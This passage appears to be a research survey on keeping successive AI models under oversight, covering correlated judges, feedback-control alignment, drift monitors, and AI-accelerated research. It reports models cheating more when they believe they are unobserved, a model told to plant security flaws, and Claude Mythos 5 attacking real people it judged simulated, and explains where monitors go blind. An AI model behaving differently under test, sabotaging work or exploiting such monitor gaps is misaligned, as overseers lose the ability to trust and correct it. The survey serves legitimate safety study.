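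Engels and colleagues measure the speed of this decline with a "control half-life", the number of steps until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. With p = 1%, the half-life is 69 steps. With p = 10%, it is 6.6 steps, or a little over three years for a company that produces two generations a year. The true half-life could be shorter than estimates from tests if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

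For the chain to have any chance of lasting forever, the failure rate has to keep falling. If step k fails with probability p_k, the chance of never failing is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no step is certain to fail, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

| Chance of failure at step k | No failure in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
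| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | About 0 | 0 |
| 10% / k | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 10% / k² | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In the second row, the failure rate drops to 0.01% by step 1,000, yet eventual failure is still certain. For a company planning only ten more generations, though, the total risk over those ten matters more than whether an infinite sum converges.

In early online debates about self-improving AI, optimists pointed out that failure chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to only about 1.1%. Critics asked what would make independent risks fall so quickly. Part of the answer may be that the risks are not independent. Suppose an oversight method is equally likely to be sound, so that it never fails, or flawed, so that it has a 10% chance of failing at each step. The long-run chance of success is then 50%, whereas with an independent 5% risk at every step it would be zero. After ten successful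 steps, the chance that the method is sound rises to 74%, and the estimated risk of the next step falls from 5% to 2.6%. But, as with Gillen's ship on the lake, a record of success is reassuring only about flaws that the earlier steps could have revealed.

Developers could also lower the risk by making each check stricter, but a check that rejects everything stops progress. For a system that modifies itself, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the probabilities of accepting unsafe changes to have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting safe ones to have an infinite sum so that improvement continues. It proves that, under certain conditions, no check can meet both requirements.

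Suppose a test result can never be more than 20 times as likely for a safe successor as for an unsafe one. A check that passes unsafe successors with probability δ then passes safe ones with probability at most 20δ. If the values of δ add up to 0.05 over all future generations, developers should expect to accept at most one safe successor in total. *SGM* (2025), which proposes statistical tests for systems that modify themselves, proves a general version of this result. The limit may not apply if the evidence gets stronger over time or if developers can justify reusing earlier evidence. *SGM* also warns that strict accounting of risk cannot make up for a change of evaluator, and in nested oversight the evaluator changes at every step.

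### What repair changes

If people or other outside checks can detect and undo failures, a constant failure rate no longer dooms the chain. Let s now be the chance that the current overseer is trustworthy, and suppose that repair restores an untrustworthy one with probability r per step. Then

s′ = (1 − p)s + r(1 − s)

and s settles at r/(p + r). With p = 1% and r = 20%, this is 95%. The repair has to come from something whose reliability doesn't depend on the chain, such as human review, proof checking or an older model that people have studied for longer. It also has to come before the failure does irreversible harm.

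Checking every step can make very long processes reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and more than a million moves. At an error rate of 1% per move, a model would usually go wrong after about a hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues instead asked for each move several times, until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. If the wrong answers are independent, a lead of k votes reduces an error rate e to at most

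1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

If e = 1%, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one expected mistake in a million moves, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance of no mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The model used, GPT-4.1-mini, had an error rate of less than 1%, and with a lead of three it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Even in this simple puzzle, wrong answers coincided more often than they would have if the errors were independent. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted made this less common. The puzzle also suited voting, because each move had one correct answer and the model usually found it.

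### Errors that several checks share

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. More generally, two checks with the same miss rate p both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%. The second check then catches less than half of what the first one misses, instead of nine tenths. At ρ = 1, as when a model repeats its own judgment, the second check adds nothing.

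Statisticians calculate the effective number of independent judges in a panel as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations for models that choose the better of two answers. They gave five small open models two different prompts each, and the resulting panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, choosing correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, since these three models'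 errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

Results on safety data were worse. On a set of comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

Adding weaker models can help because they make different mistakes. The errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. On the general data, a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). On the safety data, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Independence is therefore useful, but some of it can come from judges being less accurate.

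*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. On the main dataset, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. On three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, and more sophisticated voting rules recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

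This problem may grow as models improve. Hossain and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) for evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. Nested oversight is especially vulnerable because a company's successive models often share training data and methods. If an overseer and its successor have learned the same falsehood, the overseer will approve answers based on it, and the successor will later approve such answers from the next model. Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that they fail independently, but a single shared flaw may go undetected by every model in the chain.

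### People who see the model's answer first

Human reviewers are the most obvious outside check, but their errors can come to match the model's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied reviewers who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with an older version of GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

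In the second study, participants used online research to check the model's longer answers. They became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, whether or not the model had guided their research. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed people or models working alone. The teams probably did better partly because people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

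A reviewer who accepts every answer adds no independent evidence, even if the review takes hours. Reviewers would probably stay more independent if they formed a judgment before seeing the model's, but they may not be able to form one on questions far beyond their knowledge. Current models are much stronger than the one in these studies, so reviewers now have better reasons to defer to them and fewer chances to notice when they shouldn't.

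### Teams in which nobody owns the result

Agents can also miss a problem that each of them could have found alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

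With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender while trading popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of its members, or even from the same team's results on another task.

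Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This made teams as safe as the single agent on the sepsis task, and nearly as safe on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6. Naming a lead without the document helped with most models on the sepsis task, but less consistently.

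Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique was enough does not necessarily conflict with this, because their critics were better than the judges at recognizing errors and each examined a complete answer. In the teams, reviewers ran on the same model as the programmers and examined one piece of the program at a time.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which group members leave a problem to someone else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs, but only 4 points more after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. The behaviors may explain less of the gap than this suggests, because the model that labeled them had access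 to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

These experiments involved no deception and no chain of generations. For nested oversight, their results support giving one overseer responsibility for the whole system and the power to change it, rather than adding more partial reviews. But a safety lead that runs on the same model as its team probably has the same blind spots. It can make sure someone looks for a problem, but it may still miss problems the rest of the team cannot recognize.

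## Proposals to hold an AI's values on target by feedback control

Checking each new model prevents its values from drifting only if someone uses the results to correct the model. In engineering, feedback control means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025) that alignment should work the same way. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.

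### Steering instead of aiming

Millidge imagines engineers who try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and never correcting its course. Turbulence and uneven thrust change the rocket's heading slightly, and over such a distance this makes it miss by millions of kilometers. The engineers might conclude that nobody can reach Mars. Real spacecraft get there because engineers on Earth and onboard computers measure the course and fire thrusters to correct it, without knowing in advance what will disturb it.

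He thinks much pessimism about RSI rests on the same omission. Developers could measure a system's values after every round of improvement and push them back towards the target. He agrees that they would fail if they had to load exactly the right values into the first system and then leave it alone.

Arithmetic supports him. If each round multiplies a deviation by 1.1, fifty rounds multiply it by 117, so the first model's deviation can be at most 1/117 of what is acceptable in the last model. If developers also subtract 30% of the deviation each round, the multiplier falls to 0.8, and the starting deviation hardly matters after fifty rounds.

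Millidge also argues that feedback control works even with a crude understanding of the system, and that a controller can be much simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a building. The second point matters because people will probably have to control superhuman systems with weaker ones.

The proposal has four parts:

- The target, or set-point, is the condition that developers want to maintain. They need a way to calculate how far a model is from it.
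- Sensors measure the deviation. Examples are evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.
- Actuators correct the deviation. The main one is further training, but developers can also edit a model's weights or activations.
- Delay is the time between a deviation and the response to it.

An actuator can be imprecise as long as it pushes in the right direction. Millidge compares it to a dial marked "go left", which is useful only if turning it makes the vehicle go left.

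### A biased sensor

Let x be a model's deviation from the target, and suppose that each round of self-improvement adds a push c. Developers measure x with a sensor that has a constant bias b, so they read x + b, and they subtract k times the reading:

x′ = x + c − k(x + b)

Setting x′ = x gives the resting value

x = c/k − b

The multiplier is 1 − k, so the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2, whatever the sensor's bias. If the sensor is biased, the loop therefore settles at the wrong value.

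With c = 1, k = 0.5 and an accurate sensor, the deviation settles at 2. If the sensor understates every deviation by 5, so that b = −5, it settles at 7. The sensor's final reading is c/k = 2 in both cases, so developers who see only their test results cannot tell the two loops apart. Correcting twice as strongly lowers the final deviations to 1 and 6. Integral control, which also responds to the sum of all past readings, can bring the reading to zero, but with the biased sensor the true deviation is still 5.

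A growing bias is worse. If each generation recognizes tests a little better and the sensor understates the deviation by an extra 0.2 every round, the reading settles at 1.6, lower than with an accurate sensor. But the true deviation rises by 0.2 per round without limit.

### Late corrections

Suppose now that the sensor is accurate but its readings arrive d rounds late. Leaving out the push,

x_{t+1} = x_t − k x_{t−d}

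With d = 1, the multipliers λ are the two solutions of λ² − λ + k = 0. Their product is k, so when k is above 1/4 and they are complex, each has size √k. The loop is therefore stable only if k is below 1. For any d, the upper limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | k must be below | k that corrects fastest | Spectral radius at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
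| 2 | 0.618 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Removing 80% of the measured deviation each round is safe without delay. With a delay of two rounds and a steady starting deviation of 1, the same policy gives 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56, and later swings to 2.15 and −3.20, because the developers keep correcting a deviation that they have already removed. They can avoid these growing swings by removing a smaller fraction k of the measured deviation each round. However, no choice of k reduces the deviation by more than a third per round in the long run, and a strong enough push away from the target in one round may do its damage before the correction takes effect.

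Delay also reduces a system's tolerance for other changes. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyze an AI agent that runs a physical system, such as a vehicle, while retuning its controller, switching between controllers, rearranging its software or revising its goals. They use a Lyapunov function V that falls at a rate γ when the agent changes nothing. Retuning, revising goals and delay each slow the fall, and each switch can multiply V by up to ν. With one kind of switch, their condition for stability is

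γ > R + G + D + (ln ν)/T

where R, G and D are the losses from retuning, goal revision and delay, and T is the average time between switches. If γ = 1 and ν = 2, switches must be at least 0.69 time units apart on average. If retuning and delay each use up 0.3 of the margin, the minimum rises to 1.7.

Eslami and Yu describe this as a shared stability budget. In a simulated system with two variables, the formula for the case without retuning or delay required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulation became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. They acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify for language models. By analogy, an AI company could lose stability by shortening its training cycle, changing its methods and letting its evaluations fall behind, even if each change would have been safe alone.

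### Observability and controllability

A sensor can be accurate and still miss a deviation, if the deviation lies in a direction that the sensor does not measure. Control engineers call a system observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its whole state. They call it controllable if some sequence of corrections can move it to any state. For a linear loop

x′ = Jx + Bu, with readings y = Cx

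where u is the correction, the system is observable if the rows of C, CJ, CJ² and so on together span every direction. It is controllable if the columns of B, JB, J²B and so on do.

The model and scorer from the first section show how this can fail. All four entries of J were 0.5, and their shared error had a multiplier of 1. If developers measure only the disagreement m − s, then C = (1, −1) and CJ = (0, 0), so the shared error never affects the readings. The correlated judges in the previous section pose the same problem, since comparing them doesn't reveal an error they all make. If developers compare the model with an outside standard, then C = (1, 0) and CJ = (0.5, 0.5), and they can work out both the model's error and the scorer's from two rounds of readings.

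A correction that moves the model and scorer by equal amounts in opposite directions also leaves their shared error unchanged, whereas correcting the model alone reduces it. Engineers can ignore a direction that they can't observe or control if deviations along it die out on their own, but deviations along a neutral direction persist.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research needs formal control theory of this kind. In Perrier's view, much of the research consists of observations about particular models that are hard to generalize, and researchers lack a clear account of how different controls interact. The paper therefore divides AI systems into ten layers, from physical circuits to social governance, each with its own measurements and controls. Perrier also responds to the objection that such systems are too complicated for formal methods, arguing that stochastic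 control, which models noise, can give bounds that hold with high probability where absolute guarantees are unattainable.

One of Perrier's illustrations connects the training layer to the behavior layer. In round t the weights w change by a chosen update u and some noise, and a safety score y is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise:

w_{t+1} = w_t − u_t + noise
y_t = c·w_t + noise

Here J is the identity matrix, so CJ equals C, and developers can learn about only one direction from the score, however long they watch it. In a model with ten billion weights, a controller could hold the score on target while noise moved the weights in a random walk in all the other directions. Perrier's controller for the weights avoids this by penalizing their distance from a desired setting, w*. Developers can read the weights, but nobody knows what w* is for an aligned model.

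Millidge is optimistic about observability in principle because people will probably control the hardware and have full access to the AI's weights, activations and code. He expects observability in practice to require significant advances in interpretability.

### A drift monitor in use

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a model that repeatedly revises its own work. The monitor's Goal Drift Index compares the latest answer with the first and combines changes in meaning (weight 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). Revision stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks every rule that applies to it, or if quality stops changing. Sahoo and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 18 tasks, then ran it on 189, with the language model Qwen3-8B revising its answers for up to 20 cycles.

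| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model improved most where rules were easy to check. On truthfulness, where it improved least, 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications.

These results give little evidence about whether the monitor prevented drift, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without it. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The loop works by prompting the model with feedback on its last answer and having it try again, while its weights stay the same. Retraining could cause kinds of drift that cannot occur in this experiment.

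The index is also a flawed sensor. Its component for meaning ranges from 0 to 1 and can add at most 0.38 to the index, so even a complete change of meaning cannot reach the 0.44 threshold unless something else changes as well. The index also measures distance from the model's first answer. If that answer was wrong, correcting it counts as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may not reveal a misaligned starting point.

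### A guarantee that holds

Feedback gives a guarantee about one quantity, the rate of observed violations, without requiring a model of the AI system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this method to let weaker models restrain a stronger agent.

In each situation, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score. One action must be a safe default, such as doing nothing. The overseers score every action, and each action receives a penalty equal to the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

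usefulness − z × penalty

where z is the level of caution. If an action is 0.6 points more useful than the default and has a penalty of 2, the system chooses it only when z is below 0.3.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adjusts its caution:

z_{t+1} = z_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the violation rate the developers will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, a violation raises z by 0.95η and a safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen safe actions offset one violation.

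To get the guarantee, add up this equation over T actions. On the left, every intermediate value of z cancels, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and what remains is

z_T − z₀ = η(total loss − αT)

Dividing by ηT gives

average loss = α + (z_T − z₀)/(ηT)

The average can exceed α by a lasting amount only if z keeps rising, and it cannot. Above some level z_max, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always chooses the default, which causes no loss, and z falls. It can therefore pass z_max by at most one step of size η, and

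average loss ≤ α + [(z_max − z₀)/η + 1]/T

If z starts at 0, with z_max = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the excess is at most 9 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.9 points after 1,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough one served as the safe default. For about half the problems, the researchers secretly told the model to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions. Each copy had only four randomly chosen files for context.

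| Tolerated rate | Deployed solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Violation rates were close to their targets. Even when the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate stayed within about two points of the target. In a text-based game with 100 moves, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave ethical violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight.

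At a target of 5%, the system solved about half as many software problems as it did without oversight. The rule reduces caution whenever nothing goes wrong, so over time the actual rate tends to rise to the tolerated rate.

Delayed measurements do much less harm here than in the delay table. A delay of D rounds adds only D/T to the bound, because the guarantee covers only the average loss and allows the level of caution to swing widely. Random errors in the observed loss also average out, but a consistent error remains in the average. For example, if the system observes only half of the violations, a target of 5% permits a true rate of 10%.

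The method therefore depends on someone finding out whether each action caused harm. In the software experiment, Overman and Bayati knew this because they had planted the flaws. They acknowledge that in real use, reliable labels of harm may be rare or the judge may be fallible, and that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also restrains what an agent does without changing its goals.

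### Sensors that models recognize

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's current sensors as fixed sets of evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a growing problem for such tests.

Evaluation awareness has become common. Hobbhahn's 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors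 catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A model can suspect a test without acting differently, so the 96% is not itself a measure of bias. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that comes closer. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

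If the figures for Fable 5.2 held generally, a test that the model recognized would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating. Corrections would respond to about a fifth of the true deviation, and the loop would settle about five times as far from the target as it would with an accurate sensor. But the result comes from a few days' work on one environment with an unusually explicit cue, and peralice calls it very tentative.

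Interpretability offers a partial check. Suppressing one internal signal of test awareness in a Claude model moderately increased misaligned behavior, according to an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a new model) that Ivanov quotes on LessWrong. Hobbhahn likewise reported an increase in covert misbehavior.

Other evidence suggests that tests can overstate misbehavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. A model may therefore fail a test because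 it has misunderstood the test's purpose.

A model can also do real harm while believing that its situation is artificial. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

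The sign of b is therefore uncertain, and it may differ between models and between tests. Developers can't subtract a bias from their readings if they don't know its direction. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. That estimate matters more for a control loop than the 43% figure does.

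### Actuators with narrow effects

Further training changes models, but often only in situations like those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and found that training directly on cases resembling a test of misbehavior improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

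Narrow effects are dangerous in combination with incomplete sensors. Suppose that self-improvement pushes two traits off target by c each round, and that developers can measure only the first, x. Training corrects x by kx, and a fraction g of that correction carries over to the second trait, y:

x′ = x + c − kx
y′ = y + c − gkx

The measured trait settles at x = c/k. Substituting this into the second equation gives y′ = y + (1 − g)c, so the unmeasured trait drifts by a constant amount each round unless the correction carries over to it completely (g = 1). With c = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 0.3, the measured deviation stays at 2 and the unmeasured one grows by 0.7 every round. Increasing k reduces x but does not slow the drift in y.

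Better training methods could raise g. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehavior to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. These results are encouraging for the proposal because they suggest that developers can choose actuators with broader effects. Developers still have to use sensors they can trust to check those effects on behavior they did not train for.

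### Objections and pauses

Readers of Millidge's post raised related doubts. One pointed out that nobody knows the equivalent, for self-improvement, of the physics that spacecraft engineers rely on. Another argued that the target is vague and that developers have no reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. If they had one, this reader said, they could adjust the weights directly by gradient descent and would not need control theory.

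The second reader is right that measurement is the harder problem. But adjusting weights in response to a measurement is itself feedback control, and in a chain of models the adjustments can still come too late or affect too little. Control theory helps here mainly by distinguishing these failures and predicting how each would appear in the measurements.

Millidge can reply to the first objection that a controller doesn't need detailed physics. He argues that even a complicated system behaves almost linearly near the target, so simple corrections work there and keep the system close enough for them to continue working. He describes this as almost an induction. The induction fails if a single round of self-improvement moves the system too far for those corrections, and no one yet knows how large such moves would be.

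A third reader thought that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. In this reader's account, they expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise; their worry is not that small errors will grow. The loop would then start outside the region that Millidge hopes to maintain, but the sensor would show no deviation. Gillen's objection to iterative testing involves similarly hidden faults.

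Millidge's proposal is most convincing on delay. Developers can pause an AI system after each round until they have finished testing and correcting it, whereas a rocket keeps moving while engineers calculate. He expects even a mostly aligned AI to want such a pause, or at least not to resist it strongly. If a round takes weeks or months, as it might when it involves retraining a model, people can also take part in the loop.

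A pause removes the delay only for faults that tests can find. Some faults appear only when people use a model, so developers learn of them after release, perhaps when the next model is already in training. Developers may therefore have to choose between early tests that models recognize and more realistic measurements that arrive late. One way to reduce this conflict is to study models with real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests this approach, partly because models may recognize hand-written prompts as tests.

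Pauses also take time, and Millidge himself considers a general halt to AI progress very unlikely because of the money invested in it. A pause between rounds is a much smaller request, but a company whose competitors don't pause would have the same reason to refuse.

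## AI systems that speed up AI research

A company loses more by pausing between generations if its own AI systems are speeding up its research. Capability has its own feedback loop, in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. There is no obvious level where capability would settle, so the main question is whether its growth slows down, stays steady or accelerates.

### The growth equation

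Let A be the capability of AI systems, measured, for example, by how much useful work they do on a fixed set of chips. A simple model of its growth is

dA/dt = gA^(1+ε)

where dA/dt is the change in A per year. The proportional growth rate is gA^ε, so g is the growth rate when A = 1. The exponent ε is the balance of two effects: better AI raises research output, but new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if ε is positive, slows if it is negative and is exponential if it is zero.

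If A starts at 1, the solution is A = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε), or e^(gt) when ε = 0. The table shows A for g = 1 per year.

| Years | ε = −0.2 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Unbounded |

All three cases begin with the same growth rate, so measuring that rate gives g but not ε. After six months the highest and lowest values of A differ by only 5%, which measurement error could easily hide. No real quantity becomes infinite, so with ε = 0.2 the equation must stop holding before year five, perhaps because software approaches the limit of what the chips can do.

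The exponent also determines whether a small lead grows or shrinks. If one company starts 1% ahead of another and both follow the equation, its lead is multiplied by A^ε. With ε = −0.2, the lead falls to 0.5% after five years. With ε = 0.2, it grows to about 5% after four years. With ε = 0, it stays at 1%, as a deviation does along a neutral direction.

### Estimating the exponent

Economists who study innovation often use a model in which growth depends on research effort R:

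dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling A doubles their effective effort on the same chips. Then R is proportional to A, and ε = λ − β.

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to software research, and growth accelerates if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from past data because, if research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software eventually settles at r times that rate.

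*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that past improvements in algorithms suggest the gains from further research could be large enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Progress could then accelerate even without more chips once AI fully automated AI research. The paper and a follow-up both rely heavily on estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

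Estimates of r can be fragile. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.2 and automated research would accelerate. If effort grew 3.5-fold, r is 0.88 and automated research would slow down. Research effort is hard to measure because it includes the number of researchers, their skill and the experiments they can afford. The past data also describe research led by people, while the prediction concerns research by AI.

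In the follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden add the initial boost from full automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from running many researchers in parallel. They guess that software improvements have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These figures combine data with judgment about systems that do not exist yet.

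### Experiments need computing power

The main objection is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, and training a large model from scratch takes months.

The equation can include this constraint. Suppose that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that ε = 0.1 when research effort grows in proportion to A. If effort instead equals labor^0.7 × experiments^0.3, and the number of experiments stays fixed, then

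ε = 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.08

and growth slows. But better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper. If the number of experiments that the same chips can run grows like the square root of A, ε rises to 0.01. Eth and Davidson rely on a similar workaround, since past algorithmic improvements have made both training runs and experiments more efficient. Small changes in how much experiments matter, or how fast they get cheaper, can therefore change the long-run prediction completely.

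### Measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence of a speed-up comes from the evaluator METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

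The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an estimated speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

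*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

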